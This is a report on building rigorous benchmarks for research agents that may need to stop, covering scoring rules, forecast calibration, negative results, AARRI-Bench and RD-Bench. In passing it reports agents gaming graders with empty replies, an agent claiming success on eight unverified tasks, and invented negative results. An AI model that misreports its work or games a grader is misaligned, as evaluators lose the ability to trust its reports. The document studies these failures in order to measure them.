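TAU-bench, a widely used benchmark, had this fault. It tests agents that handle customers' requests, and its airline part has 50 tasks, such as rebooking a flight. Some requests break the airline's rules, for example a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The grader then checks that the booking database is unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returns an empty reply passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o resolved 35%.

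In the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang (2025) also reports that the do-nothing agent beat a model identified as o3-mini in the written summary but as o4-mini-high in the transcript. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard gives o4-mini-high 18%, or 9 of the 50 tasks. The do-nothing agent passes 19 tasks, so o4-mini-high failed at least ten of those, even if all nine tasks it passed were requests it should refuse.

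Some of those failures may come from errors in the benchmark, since Princeton's *Benchmark* page now lists known problems with 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys. But even with correct keys, an empty reply would still get credit as a refusal. To prevent that, the grading would have to require a reason, such as the ticket rule that forbids the change. WebArena, a test of agents on websites, has the same weakness, because its judge accepts an empty reply on tasks where the right answer is "N/A".

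Zhu and colleagues include suitable baselines in their checklist for benchmark designers. For a test with infeasible tasks, the two most useful baselines are an agent that always stops and one that never does. Both take very little work to add, because a designer can calculate the first agent's score without running it and get the second agent by removing the option to stop.

### Paying for solutions and charging for time

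A better scoring rule awards points for solutions, subtracts points for hours spent, and gives none for stopping itself. A correct stop then helps the score only by avoiding the deduction for further hours.

Suppose a solution adds 10 points to an agent's score and each hour of work subtracts 0.2. The agent that never stops solves 30 of the 50 feasible tasks in 4 hours each and works for 20 hours on every task it fails. It gains 300 points for its solutions but loses 24 for the time spent on them and 280 for the time spent on its 70 failures, so it scores −4, compared with 0 for an agent that always stops.

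Now suppose an agent gives up after 5 hours and so loses 5 of the 30 solutions. The remaining 25 bring in 250 and cost 20, the 75 failures cost 75, and the total is 155. (The lost solutions would be the slowest ones, so the true figure would be slightly higher.)

The ranking depends on the share of infeasible tasks and on the value of a solution. Always stopping scores 0 in every row of this table:

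| Infeasible tasks out of 100 | Never stops, solution worth 10 | Stops after 5 hours, solution worth 10 | Never stops, solution worth 20 | Stops after 5 hours, solution worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 392 | 410 | 992 | 910 |
| 10 | 313 | 359 | 853 | 809 |
| 30 | 154 | 257 | 574 | 607 |
| 50 | −4 | 155 | 296 | 405 |
| 80 | −242 | 2 | −122 | 102 |

When a solution is worth 10, stopping after 5 hours scores better than never stopping, whatever share of the tasks is infeasible. This is true even when all the tasks are feasible, because this agent's long runs rarely succeed. If more than about 80% of the tasks are infeasible, the agent would do better not to start. When a solution is worth 20, never stopping is best as long as fewer than about 21% of the tasks are infeasible.

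Somebody therefore has to set a price for an hour of work and for a solution, and a designer who sets these prices after seeing the results can pick the winner. The price of an hour can come from the bill for computing and model use. The price of a solution is harder to justify, so it makes sense to fix two or three values in advance and also publish the number of solutions and hours.

The example also shows that knowing whether a task is feasible isn't enough. Suppose an agent correctly identifies the feasible tasks after 5 hours, drops the others and works on the feasible ones for up to 20 hours. It gets all 30 solutions but scores 146, less than the agent that quits after 5 hours, because it spends 20 hours on each of the 20 feasible tasks that it can't solve. An agent that could tell after 5 hours which runs would succeed, and continued only those, would score 206.

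### Two kinds of mistake

Developers can't tell from a total whether to make an agent more or less patient, so they need separate results for false continuation and false abandonment.

Cheng and colleagues could count any attempt at an infeasible task as false continuation because the missing tool was visible from the start. In research, an agent usually has to do some work before it can tell that a task is infeasible, so the hours it spends on infeasible tasks are more informative than a yes-or-no count. Such a count would give the same score to the agent that quits every infeasible task after 5 hours and the one that quits after 20, although the second wastes four times as much time.

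Chen and colleagues count the tool calls an agent makes after it has seen enough to establish the obstacle. On faults that needed outside help, agents made an average of 38.9 further calls without a tool for handing the problem to a person, and 17.5 with it. On faults that clear on a retry, GPT-5.6 Terra used the tool too early in nine runs, and its success rate fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

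A few research tasks have a point like this. In the noisy-label task described earlier, the agent has strong evidence about the ceiling once it has compared about 1,000 duplicated items. A replayed failure has no such point, so the designer can only report the hours spent.

False abandonment also takes two numbers to describe: the share of feasible tasks the agent abandons, and the share it abandons but would have solved with more time. The agent that quits after 5 hours abandons 25 of the 50 feasible tasks (50%), but would have solved only five of those (10% of the feasible tasks) with more time. To estimate the second number, a designer can resume a random sample of the stopped runs, much as Yao and colleagues did with agents that quit mathematics problems early.

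The reason an agent stops also matters. Fei and colleagues describe a run by qwen3.7-max that ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent had written a hypothesis but no experiment code, said it was ready for the next instruction, and scored 0. The outcome counts as false abandonment, but the agent seems to have been waiting for a reply rather than judging the task hopeless. Clearer instructions might fix that, but they wouldn't help an agent that misjudges evidence.

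An agent can also stop at a good time without having noticed any sign that the task is infeasible. The agent in the example drops every unfinished run at 5 hours, whatever its experiments show. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied small models that recognised when a source kept returning useless results but mostly kept using it, even when told a rule for stopping. To distinguish a deadline from a decision based on evidence, the paper recommends testing whether a stop at a given step becomes more likely as the useless results pile up. With feasible and infeasible twins, the equivalent test is whether the agent gives up sooner on the infeasible one. Even a stop based on evidence can come too soon, since the rule enforced in the paper sometimes cut off the source just before it recovered.

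### Forecasts at checkpoints

An agent's decision to stop is a single event, and it shows little about what the agent believed an hour earlier. A designer can learn more by asking the agent at fixed points in the run how likely it is to succeed in the time left.

The *Brier score* grades such forecasts. If $p_i$ is the stated probability for run $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the run succeeds and 0 when it fails, then

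$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and an agent gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. An agent that believes its chance is 30% has an expected score of 0.21 if it states 30%, 0.30 if it states 0%, and 0.37 if it states 70%.

The score also rewards telling good runs from bad ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares a code reviewer that is always 70% confident with one that is 95% confident in correct work and 30% confident in incorrect work. If 70% of the work is correct, the constant forecast is right on average but scores 0.21, while the other reviewer scores 0.03, where lower is better.

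In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for 100 difficult software tasks. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the run, at three points during it and after it. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast after the run was 77%, but it solved only 22% of the tasks. That gap alone means a Brier score of at least 0.30, while a constant forecast of 22% would have scored 0.17.

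| Model | Forecast at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Doubt was about as strong in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, even though average confidence became more accurate as the runs went on. Claude's confidence fell further on successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on failures. A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have ended successful runs at least as readily as failing ones.

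Asking the forecaster to look for bugs made the final estimates less overconfident. For GPT, the estimates fell by the same amount on good and bad patches, so a statistical correction to the original forecasts would have worked as well or better. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on bad patches, though the difference could be chance. All three models are now old. The tasks also had known fixes, so the experiment can't show how forecasts behave when no solution exists.

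Asking an agent to forecast both whether the task is feasible and whether it will succeed would be more useful than asking for one forecast. *Agentic Self-Awareness* asks for the probability that completing the task is warranted and compares the answers on feasible and blocked tasks. Kaddour and colleagues ask whether the agent will succeed. If a task is feasible but too hard for the agent, the agent should give a high probability of feasibility and a low probability of success. If it gives a low probability for both, it has mistaken its own limits for a limit of the problem.

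An evaluator can then compare an agent's forecast of success with what the agent does. In the earlier example, an agent that has worked for 5 hours would spend up to 3 more units by using the remaining 15 hours. If a solution is worth 10 units, continuing is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above roughly 30%. Five of the 75 unfinished runs would succeed, so the average forecast at that point should be about 7%. An agent that forecasts 7% and keeps working is failing to act on its forecast, whereas one that forecasts 60% is overestimating its chances.

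*Agentic Self-Awareness* keeps its forecasts out of the agent's stopping rule. If a low forecast ended the run, nobody would learn whether the run would have succeeded, and the Brier score would cover only the runs that looked promising. The sample of resumed runs also solves this problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures the success rate when an agent attempts only the half of the tasks it was most confident about early on. If the forecasts don't raise that rate above the rate for all tasks, they don't help in deciding which tasks to drop.

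Forecasts may also be least reliable where they matter most. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models often fail to abstain when they are most uncertain.

### When a negative result deserves credit

So far, the only reward for a correct stop has been the hours it saves. But a well-supported negative result is also valuable because it spares other people the same work. Any reward for negative results needs conditions, because without them the original problem returns and an agent can write "this doesn't work" on every task.

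The experiments have to be large enough to detect a useful effect. Suppose a method's score varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and the smallest gain worth having is δ. For an 80% chance of detecting that gain with the usual 5% test, each of the two methods being compared needs about

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. If σ and δ are both one percentage point, that is 16 runs each. With three runs each, the test would miss a real one-point gain about three times in four. A report should give the interval of effects that the data still allow, and a negative result is convincing only if the whole interval lies below the smallest useful gain.

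A *positive control* checks that an experiment could have found an effect. The agent runs a method known to work, or plants an effect of known size, and confirms that its setup detects it. A task in *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. A model that combines ordinary images with radar scored 41.2 on new data, below a baseline of 55.8, and the report cited this as evidence that combining them may not help. But the experiment had hardly tested that idea, because the part of the model that reads radar was producing almost no signal and another part had received no training signal for most of the logged steps.

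An agent should also try several distinct approaches before claiming that nothing works. Suppose it starts with a 50% belief that a solution exists, and each independent approach would find an existing solution 30% of the time. The agent would need nine failures to bring that belief below 5%. Failed variants of one idea lower the belief much less, as with the 20 attempts at continual learning that all used the same two ingredients.

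Few agents will have the budget for nine good attempts, so most negative claims should be narrower. An agent can support the claim "These three methods gave no gain above half a point on this dataset" by testing only those three methods. The TabPFN agent's claim would also have been supported if it had reported six failed detectors and stopped there.

The grader also needs logs to check that the experiments took place, because an agent can invent a negative claim as easily as a claim of success. Ding and colleagues cite an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had been verified. They also examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

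When the designer knows which tasks are feasible, a penalty can discourage agents from wrongly reporting that a target can't be reached. Suppose a justified report of this kind earns 2 points on an infeasible task and loses 8 on a feasible one. An agent that thinks the task is feasible with probability q expects the report to score 2(1 − q) − 8q, which is positive only when q is below 20%. An agent that made the report on every task would score −300 on the mixture of 50 feasible and 50 infeasible tasks. It would score +100 if 90 of the 100 tasks were infeasible, so the penalty can't replace the conditions on evidence.

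### A dead end in AARRI-Bench

In two existing tests, models have to answer a direct question about stopping. One is a task in AARRI-Bench, the set of 82 small research tasks by Wang, Lv and colleagues. The agent reads logs from five attempts to improve a language model's accuracy at classifying film reviews by sentiment. The attempts changed the learning rate and another training setting. The agent has to recommend that the team either continue or "stop and pivot to a different approach", citing evidence from the logs. The expected answer is to stop.

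The task requires the agent to read results and draw a conclusion, and its subject is typical of machine learning work. But an agent that recommended stopping regardless of what was in the logs would get the main decision right. The instructions also mention stopping as an option, whereas a researcher in the middle of a project has to think of it without being prompted. And the agent has no stake in the research direction, because someone else ran the experiments and it loses nothing by giving the advice.

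The radar image task guards against the opposite mistake, blaming the method before finding the faults. But its instructions reveal the right response by asking for a layered diagnosis "instead of concluding that the method is simply bad". The two tasks also differ in subject, format and the work required. A better pair would use the same instructions with two sets of logs, one in which tuning has stopped helping and one in which it still helps or a bug is hiding the gain.

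AARRI-Bench puts the dead-end task in a category called Mindset, together with tasks such as refusing an order to falsify data. The 16 combinations of model and agent software scored between 46.2% and 76.9% in this category. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 13 tasks, in which case the scores would range from six tasks passed to ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had both the lowest and the highest score, with different agent software. Because each task was tried only once, it is unclear how much of that gap is luck, and the category score is weak evidence about stopping in particular.

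Wang, Lv and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the tasks take less than ten minutes and that grading relies heavily on matching patterns in the text. In another task, a supervisor orders the agent to report only the one significant result out of twelve, which has a p-value of 0.031. If none of the twelve effects were real, there would still be about a 31% chance of getting at least one value that low. The agent has to object, but the instructions make this easier by giving the corrected threshold of 0.0042 and calling the omission selective reporting.

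### Continue, modify, branch or abandon

*Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RD-Bench, which has far more cases. A program generated 2,000 of them from written rules, 200 for each of ten kinds of decision. Each case describes a project's question, hypotheses, method, experiments, evidence and claims. For decisions about direction, the model chooses whether to continue, modify the plan, branch into another line of work or abandon the direction. Decisions about stopping are a separate kind, with three possible answers.

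Four choices are better than just stop or go, because researchers often keep part of a failed idea. The test also includes both cases where the model should continue and cases where it should abandon the idea, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

| Model | Choice of direction | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 26% | 66% |
| Small model trained without the project description | 26.7% | 35.3% |
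| Same small model trained with it | 96.7% | 100% |

The small model has 0.6 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. It was trained on 750 cases from two research fields and tested on a third. Its lead over DeepSeek probably doesn't mean that it understands research better, because the same rules produced the answers in every field, and a model that learned those rules from the training cases could apply them in any of the fields. DeepSeek had no such training, so its 26% could reflect either poor judgement or reasonable judgement that differs from the rules.

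Zeng and colleagues took 60 cases from an earlier version of the benchmark and had a model answer them without seeing the labels. Its answers matched the labels in 15 cases, or 25%, when random answers would match 23%. With 60 cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 16% to 37%. The earlier version covered three other kinds of decision and none about direction, so the check doesn't show that the direction labels are wrong. But given this result, we can't assume that a sensible reader would reach the same answers as the rules.

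Researchers could independently label a sample of the direction cases to show whether experts agree with the rules and with one another. Cases with known outcomes, such as the planted dead ends described in the previous section, would be better still. The scoring could also reflect how serious each mistake is. RD-Bench scores every wrong answer the same, but continuing with a hopeless direction usually wastes more than modifying it would. The model also makes only one choice, from a finished summary, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether it would make the same choice after twenty hours of its own work.

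### What to tell agents about the mixture

An agent needs to know how it will be scored to decide sensibly whether to stop. The instructions should therefore state how much a solution adds to the score, how much each hour of work subtracts, and that handing back a task unsolved is acceptable. It is less clear whether they should also state the share of infeasible tasks.

Telling agents what share of tasks is infeasible makes their results easier to interpret. Two agents that weigh evidence equally well will stop at different times if one assumes that 5% of tasks are infeasible and the other assumes 50%. If both know the true share, a difference in when they stop better reflects their judgement. Leaving the share out is more realistic, because researchers don't know it for their own projects, and it shows what an agent expects by default. A designer can run both versions to measure how much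 stating the share affects the results.

For a fair comparison, only the statement should change, and it should be true each time. Suppose the designer has 20 feasible tasks and 20 infeasible ones, built as twins with identical instructions. Adding 60 more feasible tasks gives a pool in which 20% are infeasible. Adding 60 infeasible ones to the original 40 instead gives a pool in which 80% are. Each run uses a fresh agent with no memory of other tasks and gives it one of the shared 40. There are three conditions:

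- The instructions don't mention the share.
- They say that the task comes from a pool in which 20% of the tasks can't be done.
- They say that the task comes from a pool in which 80% can't be done.

Both statements are true, and the designer never has to run the extra tasks. The model, tools, time limit, prices and option to stop stay the same throughout. The agent forecasts feasibility and success at the start and at each checkpoint.

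With its original numbers, the solver from the stopping model would work for up to 27.7 hours when 20% of tasks are infeasible and wouldn't start when 80% are. Real agents will probably react less strongly. To detect a drop in false continuation from 60% to 40% with 80% power, the designer needs about 94 independent runs on infeasible tasks in each condition. Five runs on each of the 20 tasks give 100, though repeated runs of one task aren't fully independent. Including the feasible twins brings the total to 600 runs. At up to 20 hours each, these could take 12,000 hours, so a first version should use tasks with short training runs.

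The opening forecast shows whether the agent took the statement into account. If neither the forecast nor the stopping time changes between conditions, the agent ignored it. If only the forecast changes, the agent took in the statement but didn't use it to decide when to stop, like the small models that judged a source useless and kept querying it. If agents told 80% stop sooner on feasible and infeasible twins alike, the statement has made them less patient but no better at telling the two apart.
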